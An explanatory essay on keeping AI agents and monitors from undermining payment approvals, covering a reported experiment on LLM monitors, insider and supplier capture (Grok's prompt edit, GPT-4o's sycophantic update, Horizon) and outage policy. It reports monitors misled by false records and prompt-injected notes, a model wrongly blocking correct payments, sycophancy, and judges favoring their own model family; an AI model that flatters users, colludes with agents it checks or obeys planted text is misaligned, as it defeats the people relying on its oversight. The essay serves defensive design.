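### Divided duties, extra signatures and matching records

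Segregation of duties means giving the steps of a sensitive task to different people. *What's at stake when organizations lack proper segregation of duties* (2019), by the accounting firm Plante Moran, lists recording, authorizing and processing payments as duties that one person shouldn't combine. OSA's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties*, which reproduces a control from the American standards agency NIST, states that nobody should have all the authority or information needed to commit fraud alone.

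Extra signatures guard against mistakes as well as fraud. At Citigroup, three people reviewed and executed each wire transfer, but the bank still sent about $900 million by mistake to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports that ten asset managers refused to return their share, and that Citigroup lost at trial before winning on appeal. According to Banking Dive, the trial judge thought the mistake was so unprecedented that the three-person process must generally have worked. One failure is indeed poor evidence of how often a process fails, but this one shows how hard it can be to get money back, which is a reason to stop wrong payments before they are sent. The U.S. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) also prioritizes preventive controls.

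A three-way match compares records from three parties. Under Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches*, the purchase order, the receiving report signed by the person who got the goods, and the vendor's invoice must all agree before the university pays. GAO's *Title 7* (1995) lets agencies pay without an invoice if their other controls are adequate, and it counts matching the goods received with the order among the essential controls.

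A three-way match would not have protected the manufacturer, because an order and a receiving report don't normally include the supplier's bank account. Checking the account requires a different record, such as the account number on file.

### When one system arranges the approvals

*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' AI agents, describes a finance agent that may prepare expense summaries, check compliance with policy, route approvals or detect anomalies. It lists segregation of duties among the things to check in such an agent. An agent that did all four tasks would influence who authorizes a payment and what they know about it. But an audit of its permissions might find no conflict, because the agent would not record, authorize or pay anything itself.

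Splitting the work among several AI agents doesn't necessarily help. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) notes that separation of duties turns into self-approval when agents can approve one another.

The choice of approvers can matter more than their number. Suppose a treasury employee notices a changed bank account 90% of the time and a production manager notices it 20% of the time. If approvers err independently, a forged invoice sent to one of each gets past both in 8% of cases (0.1 × 0.8). If the model sends it to two production managers instead, it gets past both in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8). Either way, the payment carries two valid signatures. A model that learns its routing from past approvals may send more invoices to production managers, because approvers who ask few questions finish sooner.

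A ban on approving one's own request does not prevent this. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) describes a trading system with a stricter rule. If a trade breaks the client's mandate, the approver must be someone other than the submitter and hold a specific entitlement to override. This limits the model's choice of approver to people the company has selected for the job. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping approval gates in ordinary code outside the model, and it forbids agents from getting around a refusal by trying another tool or agent.

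Routing also depends on a threshold for human review. In Microsoft's *Examples*, the controller of a fictional company sets a 10% tolerance for price differences between invoices and orders. On the manufacturer's $64,000 order, that would allow an overcharge of up to $6,400. Anyone can see that limit and dispute it. The effect of a threshold is much harder to see if the model also produces the score being compared with it. The manufacturer might require a second approver for every payment with a risk score above 70, but the forged invoice would skip that step if the model scored it 20.

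Thresholds also tend to loosen, because staff complain about unnecessary reviews but not about bad payments that nobody noticed. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from a body funded by American accounting and auditing associations, lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated transaction processing. It recommends that the people who configure an AI system not also approve its output, and that several people approve any change to a threshold. It also advises companies to test routing changes before they go live and to write down the expected routing so they can spot deviations.

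Asking people to confirm more payments is only a partial remedy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that frequent requests encourage mindless approval. Confirmation also achieves little when the person lacks the facts that would reveal the problem.

A three-way match is a weaker check if the model fills in the records that it then compares. Suppose the manufacturer ordered 8,000 boxes at $8 each but received 6,000, and the first digit on the scanned delivery note is smudged. A model that has just read the order may record 8,000. Order, receipt and invoice then agree, and the company overpays by $16,000. In the trading system, components other than the model assemble the figures for the compliance check. COSO makes a similar distinction for financial reporting. It treats managers as relying on the AI if they approve its matches using only its output, but not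 if an employee repeats all or a sample of the matches.

Some designs make sure that approvers see the payment that will go out. In *AI-GRACE* (2026), the approver checks the payee, account and amount in the bank's own interface, and any later change requires a new approval. *Provable Compliance* (2026) releases a payment that needs two approvers only when both have approved the same digest, a short code computed from the exact transaction. These measures stop a system from showing one payment and executing another, but the approver still needs another record to compare against to detect that a correctly displayed account number belongs to a fraudster.

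### Twelve monitors and three records

In an October 2026 experiment, Zanolini tested how much such records matter. An AI agent proposed payments to fictional vendors and attached a short note justifying each one. Three independent records each contained the correct account and amount: the invoice e-mail, the vendor record in the company's accounting system, and the vendor's web portal.

Four small open models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google, each read every source separately, which made twelve monitors. Each monitor saw the original request, the proposed payment, the agent's note and one source, and then approved or rejected the payment.

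Zanolini tried to mislead the monitors mainly by putting false information in one source, which reached only the four monitors that read it, or misleading text in the agent's note, which reached all twelve. In some tests the aim was to get a fraudulent payment approved, and in others it was to get a correct one blocked. After a pilot, Zanolini set the hypotheses and pass marks for a larger study of 6,560 new cases before running it.

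Wrong approvals followed the sources. In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases, any monitors that wrongly approved the payment all read the same source. Zanolini also ranked the pairs of monitors by how often they failed together, counting both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and checked what predicted the ranking:

| What two monitors had in common | Rank correlation with failing together |
|---|---|
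| Same source | 0.70 |
| Same model family | 0.01 |
| Similar errors on cases without misleading input | −0.11 |

The last row shows a risk of choosing monitors because their errors rarely coincide on benchmarks. Two models that seldom make the same mistakes on ordinary questions can still both accept a false invoice.

The design guaranteed part of this result, since a false invoice can't mislead a monitor that never reads invoices. But the experiment could have turned out differently. Some model families might have detected the false records, but all four accepted them. The agent's note might also have led monitors to approve fraud regardless of which source they read, but it almost never did.

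The pattern held for much stronger models. Zanolini ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 340 of the pilot's cases, again having each model read each source. The three models gave identical verdicts all 1,020 times. They were wrong exactly when the source they had read contained a false record. Zanolini did not set hypotheses for these tests in advance.

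### Wrongly blocked payments

A monitor can also fail by rejecting a correct payment. The supplier then goes unpaid, and staff may start overriding the system to get their work done.

The agent's note blocked correct payments far more effectively than it got fraud approved. In the larger study, Zanolini tried 38 misleading texts aimed at one or two model families. All 38 made Mistral's model reject at least half of the correct payments, averaged over its three sources. Alibaba's model rejected that many for 17 of the texts, Meta's for 9 and Google's for none, although Google's was the smallest of the four. Zanolini had predicted that monitors from the same family would tend to block together, but the rank correlation was only 0.17. Blocking depended instead on how readily each model followed instructions in its data.

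The larger DeepSeek-V3.2 was no more resistant to misleading texts than the small models, and wrongly blocked 45% of correct payments in a similar test. Opus and Astra ignored all the misleading texts, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon ignored all but one. When Zanolini hid the note from the small monitors, they made almost as few wrong refusals as they did without any misleading input. A company can therefore remove much of this problem by not showing monitors the requester's explanation, though a monitor that judges whether an expense is reasonable may need it.

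Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the invoice e-mail contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, and none when the extra line was neutral. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none in either case. It is reasonable to suspect a document that someone may have altered, but an outsider could exploit that suspicion to hold up payments.

### Safe and live rules

An approval rule decides which combinations of approvals release a payment. Zanolini calls a rule safe if it never executes a bad action and live if it never blocks a good one. A rule can easily be safe by refusing everything or live by approving everything. Whether it can be both depends on which monitors can approve a bad action together and which can refuse a good one together.

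Two panels each have three monitors, one for the invoice, one for the vendor record and one for the portal. Panel A uses a language model on the invoice and rule engines on the other two. A rule engine is ordinary software that compares fields such as the account number, so a false record can affect it but persuasive text can't. Panel B differs only in using a language model on the portal. An attacker can either falsify one record or write a note that persuades every language model to reject.

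| Situation | Panel A: who approves | Panel B: who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct payment, nothing misleading | All three | All three |
| Fraud, with a false vendor record | Vendor-record engine only | Vendor-record engine only |
| Correct payment, with a misleading note | Both rule engines | Vendor-record engine only |

Requiring two approvals works for Panel A. The fraudulent payment gets one approval and is stopped, while the correct payment gets two and goes through. The rule also works if the attacker falsifies one of the other records, because only the monitor that reads that record gives the wrong verdict.

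No rule works for Panel B. Whether the payment is fraudulent or correct, the company sees one approval from the vendor-record engine and two rejections. If it pays, a false vendor record will let a fraud through. If it refuses, a misleading note will stop any payment the attacker chooses. The company has to choose its rule before it knows which attack it faces, so the two attacks don't have to happen on the same day.

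The general condition uses three sets. M is the set of all monitors, A is any set that an attacker can mislead into approving a bad payment, and R is any set that an attacker can mislead into blocking a good one. A safe and live rule exists exactly when:

A ∪ R ≠ M, for every possible A and R

If some A and R together include every monitor, then every monitor outside R belongs to A. When R blocks a good payment, only these monitors can still approve it, but an attacker can also persuade them to approve a bad one. The company cannot tell the two cases apart. In Panel B, A is the vendor-record engine and R is the two language models.

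### Counting sources, not votes

The monitors that wrongly approved a payment had all read the same source, so Zanolini proposed releasing a payment only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two sources between them. Under this rule, two approvals based on different sources are enough to release a payment that four approvals based on the same invoice would not.

The twelve-monitor panel shows why ordinary voting does worse. A false record can mislead all four monitors that read it, so a safe vote with equal weights needs at least five approvals. The most effective misleading notes left only two to four monitors approving a correct payment, so a five-vote rule would block it. In most of these cases, the remaining approvers had read two or more sources, so the source rule would release the payment.

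Zanolini chose the settings of each voting rule on half of the attacks and compared the rules on the other half:

| Rule for releasing a payment | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (7 of 12) approves | 0.0% | 57.1% |
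| All 12 approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best equally safe voting rule blocked 7.4%. Nearly all of these payments came with misleading input, so neither figure predicts how many a company would block in an ordinary week. The gap shrank to about 4 to 5 percentage points when Zanolini chose the settings without the texts aimed at one family and then tested the rules on those texts. When an attacker could pick the worst available input for each rule, the source rule blocked 10% of correct payments, the weighted vote 60% and the majority vote all of them.

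With Opus and Astra as monitors, the source rule lost its advantage. Weighted votes did just as well because the misleading notes didn't work on either model. Requiring every monitor to approve was still a poor choice, because one falsified source was enough to block a correct payment.

The source rule is sensitive to chance errors. Once a false record has misled its four readers, a mistaken approval by any one of the other eight monitors releases the payment. If each of the eight erred independently 1% of the time, this would happen in 7.7% of such frauds (1 − 0.99⁸), and adding monitors would make it more frequent. In the larger study, it happened in about 0.1% of fraud cases. A stricter version of the rule, which required at least two approvers besides the readers of any one source, let no fraud through but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. Zanolini had predicted a loss of at most 2 percentage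 points.

The manufacturer could also apply the source rule to people. All the approvers who had read the forged e-mail, or the model's summary of it, would together count as one source for the account number. The head of production's knowledge that the boxes had arrived would not count, because it has no bearing on the account. The rule would have stopped the payment, because the vendor record still held the old number. It would also have delayed a genuine change of bank until someone confirmed it through the supplier's portal or by phoning a number already on file.

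Sources must actually be independent to count separately. If the mediating system had copied the new account number from the e-mail into the vendor record, the two would have agreed, and someone counting carelessly would have counted two sources. Zanolini notes that sources behind a common feed count as one. By the same logic, three records that reach the approvers only through one model's summary also count as one.

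### The failed worst-case test

Zanolini's most ambitious hypothesis was that the twelve monitors would meet the condition for a safe and live rule against every attack in the study, but they did not. One misleading note made ten of the twelve reject at least half of the correct payments. The other two both read the invoice, and a false invoice could make them approve a fraud. As with Panel B, therefore, no rule based on the monitors' verdicts could have been both safe and live. Zanolini reported this as a negative result, as the study's plan required.

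Adding a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compared the payment with the vendor record, fixed the panel. When tested with the note that had made the original panel fail, the engine and the two invoice readers approved the correct payment, so the approvals came from two sources. Zanolini had planned this secondary test in advance. With the engine added, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best voting rule blocked 5.8%.

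One engine is not enough if an attacker can falsify one record and also mislead every language model about the same correct payment. Even if the false record is not the engine's, only the engine approves, and the source rule blocks the payment. For correct payments to go through when an attacker can falsify b records, a company needs 2b + 1 monitors that text cannot persuade, each with its own record. If b is one, the company needs three such monitors, and two will still approve.

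Zanolini concedes that three rule engines could do the whole job without a language model if all the records were tables with the same fields. But records often come in other forms, such as an e-mailed invoice or a web portal, and something has to read these before a rule engine can compare the amounts. A payment may also match every record and still be a duplicate, or go to a supplier that the company has dropped. Language models can look for such problems on every payment, while people are too slow for that and are better kept for disputed cases.

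Requiring two sources rather than all of them also means that an overcautious model blocks fewer correct payments. Suppose a rule engine reads the vendor record, and two language models read the invoice and the portal. If the invoice and the portal both look tampered with, and each model independently rejects 30% of correct payments, as Opus did, 91% still go through (1 − 0.3²). If all three monitors had to approve, only 49% would (0.7²).

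### How far the results carry over

All these figures come from one invented payment task. Zanolini expects the results to carry over to refunds, changes of bank details and requests for access, where a company can also check each field against records that the requester doesn't control. The results carry over less clearly to matters of judgement, such as whether a price is fair. Two competent monitors can disagree about a price without either being wrong, and there may be only one source of information.

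The monitors' instructions also affected the result. Under the first version, Meta's model approved 6 of 20 plain frauds when it read the vendor record, even though nothing in the test was designed to mislead it. Zanolini then told the monitors to compare the payment with the record field by field, and none of the twelve approved any of the 20. Both tests came before any of the attacks, but Zanolini thinks the new instructions plausibly explain why the small models so rarely let fraud through. A company with vaguer instructions might see more stray approvals, and the source rule is especially sensitive to those.

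The experiment also assumed that every request was legitimate. A dishonest employee who invents a supplier, enters it in the vendor record and raises an order can produce a payment that agrees with every record the monitors see. Counting sources would not stop such a payment. For these cases, Zanolini suggests authenticated requests, lists of permitted payees and approval by two people. Two-person approval works only if the second person can tell that the supplier doesn't exist.

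## Who can steer the system: attackers, insiders and the supplier

An employee can steal from a company by billing it through a fake supplier, without manipulating the AI model that reviews its payments. Other people can get the decisions they want from the model by writing text that it reads, learning which requests it never flags, editing its instructions, updating it, or altering its training data. Anyone who can do this reliably has captured the company's oversight.

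### How a rare weakness becomes a reliable one

Suppose the manufacturer's model misses 0.5% of fraud attempts. It misses every fraud that uses one type of document, which accounts for 0.4% of attempts, and only 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Fraudsters who don't know this get through about once in 200 attempts, but one who does can send only that type of document and get through every time.

More generally, if type i makes up a share fᵢ of attempts and the model misses a share mᵢ of that type, an accuracy test measures the average:

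average miss rate = Σ fᵢ·mᵢ

Someone who chooses the cases faces the largest mᵢ rather than the average. If the manufacturer removed every error in the first group, the overall average would fall from 0.5% to 0.4%, but the informed fraudster would still succeed every time.

How much work it takes to find the weakness depends on a person's access. An outsider who tries documents at random needs 250 attempts on average to hit the weak type, and the model catches nearly all the earlier ones, which gives the fraud team plenty of warning. An employee who can read the record of closed alerts might find the same weakness in an afternoon without triggering an alert. Someone who can edit the model's instructions can create a new weakness.

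A weakness created this way can be so narrow that an audit misses it. If the edit affects only one supplier's invoices, and those make up 1 in 2,000 payments, a random sample of 300 payments has only a 14% chance of including any of them.

### Outsiders and staff

An LLM receives both its instructions and the material it has to judge as text, so it can mistake words in an invoice or e-mail for instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An outsider who uses it can affect only the cases that contain the outsider's text, unless the system stores what it has read and uses it later. Anyone who opens the original document could notice the planted instructions, but an approver who reads only the summary probably won't.

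Better models seem much less vulnerable to misleading notes. In Zanolini's payment experiment, nearly all such notes had no effect on the strongest models, although false records still misled them.

Text that steers one company's model may also work at other companies that use the same model with similar instructions. Each company sees only the attempts against itself. The supplier could spot the pattern across its customers if its contracts let it look.

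Employees can exploit the system without writing anything unusual. A buyer who submits 30 requests a month sees which ones come back with questions and gradually learns what the model ignores. Staff have always learned such gaps, like the amount below which nobody asks for a second signature. A model may be easier to learn than a group of human reviewers because its answers can vary little between runs.

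A reviewer who sees one request at a time is unlikely to notice an employee who submits bad ones, because each request can look acceptable. Someone who compares the employee's requests over a year has a better chance. Random checks also help, since the employee can't predict which requests they will cover. Suppose people examine 2% of approved requests and recognize every bad one they examine. An employee who submits 50 bad requests then has a 36% chance of escaping detection, and one who submits 100 has a 13% chance.

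### The edit to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that a model receives with each user's question. Anyone who can edit it can change the model's behavior in every conversation without retraining the model.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody edited the system prompt that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, uses to answer users on the social network X. xAI called the edit unauthorized in a post reproduced by Neowin (2025), and said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began answering unrelated questions with posts about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed the fault, and it was gone after a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

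xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but whoever made this one got round it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. The company did not name the person or explain how they had gained access. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. By xAI's own account, then, unauthorized edits reached users twice in about three months.

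xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and inviting comments on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from editing prompts without review, and a round-the-clock team to look for incidents that its automated systems miss.

Users caught the May edit quickly because Grok's posts were public and plainly off topic. If someone told the manufacturer's model to treat one supplier as low risk, that supplier's invoices would go through with less scrutiny, and nobody would see anything odd on their screen. The people best placed to notice would be those who can read the model's instructions, and in a small company they may be the same people who can edit them.

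COSO advises that several people should approve a change to a threshold. That would help here too, but only if the software enforces it. A company can also keep a copy of the approved instructions where the model's administrators can't reach it, and have separate software compare it with the live version every few minutes. This detects an edit even if the person who made it bypassed the review.

### The update to GPT-4o

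A supplier can change a model's behavior for many customers at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change in unusual detail. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

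OpenAI did not intend this. The company trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

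OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though user approval is a poor test for a model that pleases users too much. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and no release test measured it. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

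By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Customers had little chance to prepare because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce the update in advance. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little.

This was a supplier error, not capture, because nobody was steering the model for their own benefit. But a supplier that wanted to make a model more lenient towards certain requests could deliver the change in the same way, as could one of its employees who was dishonest and had enough access. Few customers could spot a change that affected only those requests, and far fewer people read the output of a company's mediating system than were reading ChatGPT's that weekend.

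The update went out through ChatGPT. A company that connects to a model directly can often choose a fixed version, which protects it from unannounced changes until the supplier retires that version. The nightly planted tests that Canale recommends would also help, but they reveal only changes in the behavior they cover.

### Tampered training data

Changes to what a model learns from are the hardest to inspect. People can read a system prompt, but training changes the model's internal numbers, and there may be billions of them. Publishing Grok's prompts lets outsiders see an edit like the one in May, but publishing GPT-4o's prompts would not have revealed its new reward signal.

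How far the tampering reaches depends on where the false data enters. False data in the texts used to train a base model could affect every company that uses that model or one derived from it. False data in one company's record of past approvals affects only that company, but an ordinary employee may be able to put it there. If staff habitually approve one supplier's invoices without checking them, a model that learns from past approvals, as Ramp's does, may treat the supplier as safe, whether the staff were lazy or dishonest.

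A weakness that a model learns from false examples may appear only with inputs that resemble them, so a test has to include such inputs to find it. The people who choose the training data are in a better position than testers to notice the false examples, if they check where each batch came from. If the organization keeps dated copies of the data, it can later remove a suspect batch and retrain the model to see whether its behavior changes.

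### Horizon: the accounts, the debts and the evidence

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 1999. Horizon is not AI, but it shows what can happen when overseers get nearly all their information from one system. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch had less, the Post Office required the postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, to make up the shortfall.

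The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the roll-out that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. It also found that some Post Office employees knew or should have known this. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) explains that postmasters had to use Horizon, had no other system to turn to, and could not dispute a figure within it. A branch could not begin a new accounting period until its postmaster had declared the previous period's accounts complete. When postmasters phoned the helpline to challenge a shortfall, the Post Office treated the money as an undisputed debt. Some paid with their own or borrowed money. Others could not pay and falsified their accounts to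 hide a shortfall they did not accept responsibility for, and the Post Office prosecuted some of them for that.

The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, and from 2000 to 2013 it used Horizon's data as proof that money was missing. It also used the data to recover the supposed losses from postmasters. One system therefore produced the accounts, the alleged shortfalls and the evidence against people who disputed them. The inquiry concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands had been held responsible for illusory losses. It counted about 10,000 people eligible for redress in 2025. By October 2026, 87% of claims had been settled and the cost had passed £1.7 billion, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026).

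More evidence from the same system could not show which postmasters were guilty. Suppose 100 branches have unexplained shortfalls, 20 caused by theft and 80 by software faults. A prosecutor who assumes that the software is always right will accuse all 100 postmasters and be wrong about 80. A second Horizon printout would show a shortfall for the innocent and the guilty alike, so the prosecutor needs a record that differs between the two groups.

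Fujitsu had such a record, an audit log of every keystroke made in a branch. Obtaining it would have taken time and money, and the Post Office used less reliable management data instead. Mr Justice Fraser, who heard the postmasters' claims in the High Court, could think of no sensible reason not to consult the log in a dispute. Fujitsu also kept records of known faults, which the Post Office had a contractual right to see. As far as the Court of Appeal was aware, none of the 42 appellants had received these records when they were prosecuted.

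Fujitsu staff could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's records without the postmaster's knowledge, and Fraser found that an inserted transaction "would look as though the SPM [sub-postmaster] had done it". Several branches reported phantom sales around 2000, and Royal Mail engineers saw them happen at one branch. Fujitsu still blamed users, a conclusion Fraser called "simply and entirely unsupportable".

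By 2010 the Post Office also had its past prosecutions to protect. An internal report that August cited them as evidence that postmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. This was circular, because the prosecutions had relied on Horizon. The report also discussed an independent review, but warned that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own systems, all prosecutions would stop and earlier convictions would be questioned. The Post Office did not appoint outside reviewers until 2012.

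Horizon's problems began as software errors but came to resemble capture. The Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the evidence, and both had reasons to defend the system. Checks that should have given the Post Office accurate accounts ended up protecting Horizon's reputation. How much each person knew is a separate question, and the inquiry left the detailed evidence on it to later volumes. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reported in mid-2026 that the final report would not appear before September.

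If a company accused an employee of fraud because of a language model's summary, the employee would be in much the same position as the postmasters, unless the employee could get the original records and have someone independent look at them. The postmasters' case doesn't show how often language models are wrong.

### A supervisor who colludes

The Post Office had the right to decide whom to prosecute, but it depended on Fujitsu to investigate faults. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. At the manufacturer, the head of production had formal authority over the payment, but whoever could steer the summary had much of the real authority.

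*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal article 1986) models what happens when the person with the information is disloyal. In its main example, a worker (the agent) makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner (the principal) sees that the parts have arrived but can't judge their quality before paying. An engineer (the supervisor) inspects a sample and reports the number of faults, but can understate it.

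If the owner can see every payment among the three, the problem is easy to solve. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner can then cut the worker's pay after a bad report, just as if the owner had inspected the parts.

Hidden payments ruin this arrangement. Suppose a bad report costs the worker $100. The worker can offer the engineer $40 for a clean report, which leaves the worker $60 better off and the engineer $40. The owner could pay the engineer $100 for every bad report, so that lying no longer raises the pair's combined income. But that income would then be the same whether the parts were good or bad, so if the two had agreed in advance to share it, neither would have a financial reason to care about quality.

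In this extreme case, Tirole concludes that the engineer is useless and the owner would not hire one. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner can tie the engineer's pay to a later indication of quality, such as how many parts customers return. Tirole expects most hidden payments in practice to be favors rather than money, and cites studies of two French organizations in which foremen mostly sided with their workers.

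A model has no wage and no use for favors, so it resembles the engineer in the version without hidden payments. This is an advantage over a foreman who has to get along with the same workers every day. But the people who configure the model can still take bribes, and one corrupt edit to its instructions can be worth more than one corrupt report, because the edit affects every later payment until somebody finds it. A bribed engineer has to lie about each new batch and may later ask for more money or confess. If the dishonest requester can also edit the instructions, there is no accomplice and no hidden payment for an investigator to trace.

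*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to a supervisor whom the agent pays in advance to stop looking. The software equivalent would be to exempt a supplier from triage rather than change its description in the summary. An exemption may be harder to detect because it produces no false report to compare with the facts.

If employees rate a mediating system's decisions and its supplier trains the model on those ratings, the model can become lenient even when nobody is dishonest, because the people rating it are the people it supervises, and they will often prefer leniency. An update to GPT-4o showed that ratings can help push a model in this direction. An organization can reduce the risk by not training the model on ratings from people whose requests it reviews.

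Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier, which may explain why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. The theory also predicts that organizations will limit supervisors' discretion with impersonal rules. Both ideas can apply to software. An organization should rotate the administrator who writes the model's instructions, since replacing the model does little good if the same person writes the instructions for the new one. The fixed line showing a changed account number is an example of an impersonal rule, and no edit to the model's instructions can remove it.

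### Suppliers that review their own agents

A company may buy from one supplier both the AI agents that do its work and the model that checks them. In Tirole's terms, the agent and the supervisor then belong to the same firm, so their interests coincide without a secret deal. Every problem the checking model reports is also a complaint about another of the supplier's products.

The supplier can steer oversight without rigging the model. It may choose the default alert threshold, decide what counts as an incident, and pick which complaints to fix first. Even an honest supplier faces more pressure to make the model lenient than strict, for the same reason that thresholds tend to loosen inside a company. In the documented case of the phantom sales, Fujitsu investigated its own product and blamed the users.

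Technical bias can add to commercial bias, because AI judges tend to favor answers from their own model family and to approve mistakes they would have made themselves.

The supplier's review is still worth having. The supplier knows how its agents work and may be able to see details of their operation that no customer can. It also has a reputation to lose, which may be why OpenAI published an unflattering account of its own GPT-4o update. A company can benefit from the supplier's knowledge by letting the supplier's model block the agents' actions but not approve them. A model that is too lenient will then catch less, but it can't release a payment that another check has stopped.

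The contract can also change the supplier's incentives. According to Tirole, collusion costs the principal nothing in the exceptional case where the supervisor is indifferent to risk and bears the whole financial result of the agent's work. A supplier that had to refund every loss from fraud its agents let through would come close to this, and the manufacturer would get its $64,000 back. The supplier would then have a reason to dispute whether a loss was its fault, so a third party would have to decide. The company would also need access to the logs and would have to use it. The Post Office had a contractual right to Fujitsu's fault records for years without using it.

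### Is one system easier to guard?

A defender of a single system can reply that all these routes are easier to watch when there is only one set of instructions, one list of people who can edit it and one log. Each additional system adds a supplier to trust and more passwords to protect, and leaves the same security staff with less time for each system. The Grok and GPT-4o cases partly support this reply. Both faults affected many users at once, but xAI had only one prompt to correct and OpenAI had only one model to roll back.

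Whether several systems are safer than one depends on what somebody gains by capturing one of them. Suppose a company puts all its effort into guarding one system, and the chance that somebody captures it is 1% each year. Suppose also that if the company spread the same effort over three systems, each would have a 3% chance of being captured, independent of the others.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that somebody can force a payment through |
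|---|---|
| One well-guarded system | 1% |
| Three systems, any of which can release a payment | 8.7% |
| Three systems, two of which must approve | 0.26% |
| Three systems, all of which must approve | 0.003% |

The reply is right about the second row. A company that gives three departments their own systems, each able to release payments alone, triples the number of targets and guards each one less well. If all three systems must agree, capturing them all is much harder than capturing one well-guarded system, even if each of the three is poorly guarded. But anyone who captures just one of them can block payments, and the chance that at least one is captured is 8.7%.

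These figures also depend on nobody controlling more than one of the systems. If one administrator can edit all three, and there is a 1% chance each year that this person turns dishonest or has a password stolen, none of the arrangements can bring the annual risk below 1%. Buying models from three suppliers does little to protect a company against an insider with administrator access to all of them.

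An investigator can follow a payment more easily through one complete log than through three that record different things. But Horizon's complete log did not protect the postmasters, because the supplier held it and the Post Office did not use it to settle disputes. A company with a single system could send its outside auditor a copy of every log entry and every version of the instructions as they are created, and prevent the model's administrators from changing that copy.

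## Outages and sudden withdrawal of the system

Even a well-guarded system can stop responding. Suppose the manufacturer's model goes down on a Monday morning. Alerts from the payment software pile up unread. Payments either wait, because nothing assigns them to an approver, or go out unchecked, depending on a setting somebody chose years ago and may have forgotten. The head of production gets a list of requests with no summaries. The fraud analysts who used to read every alert could step in, but the company may have let some of them go when the queue got shorter, and the rest are out of practice.

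### What failing open and failing closed cost

The costs of failing open (letting actions go ahead) and failing closed (making them wait) depend on which of its three jobs the model has stopped doing:

| Role | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Whatever set off the alert carries on, so an attacker gains time | The company halts everything with an unread alert, nearly all of it harmless |
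| Routing approvals | Payments go out with no approver, or with one who can't spot the problem | Good payments stop, and suppliers may charge late fees or hold back deliveries |
| Summaries | Approvers sign after seeing little more than a name and an amount | Approvers must read the files: at 15 minutes each, 80 requests take 20 hours |

During an outage, letting payments through unchecked (failing open) costs an average of r·L per payment, where r is the share of payments that are frauds the check would have stopped and L is the loss from each. The company should compare this with the cost of delaying the payment. Suppose 1 in 100 payments to a changed bank account is a $64,000 fraud. Letting these payments through costs an average of $640 each, far more than a day's delay normally would. For a $500 bill to an account the company has used for years, where perhaps 1 in 10,000 is a fraud,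 the average loss is 5 cents. The company should hold payments to changed accounts and release small bills to long-used ones, using a fixed rule outside the model because the model's risk scores are unavailable during an outage.

The value of r can rise if fraudsters know when the check is down, which they can learn from suppliers' public status pages. If frauds arrive at random, a check that fails open 0.5% of the time lets through 0.5% of the frauds it would otherwise catch, but a fraudster who waits for an outage gets all of theirs through.

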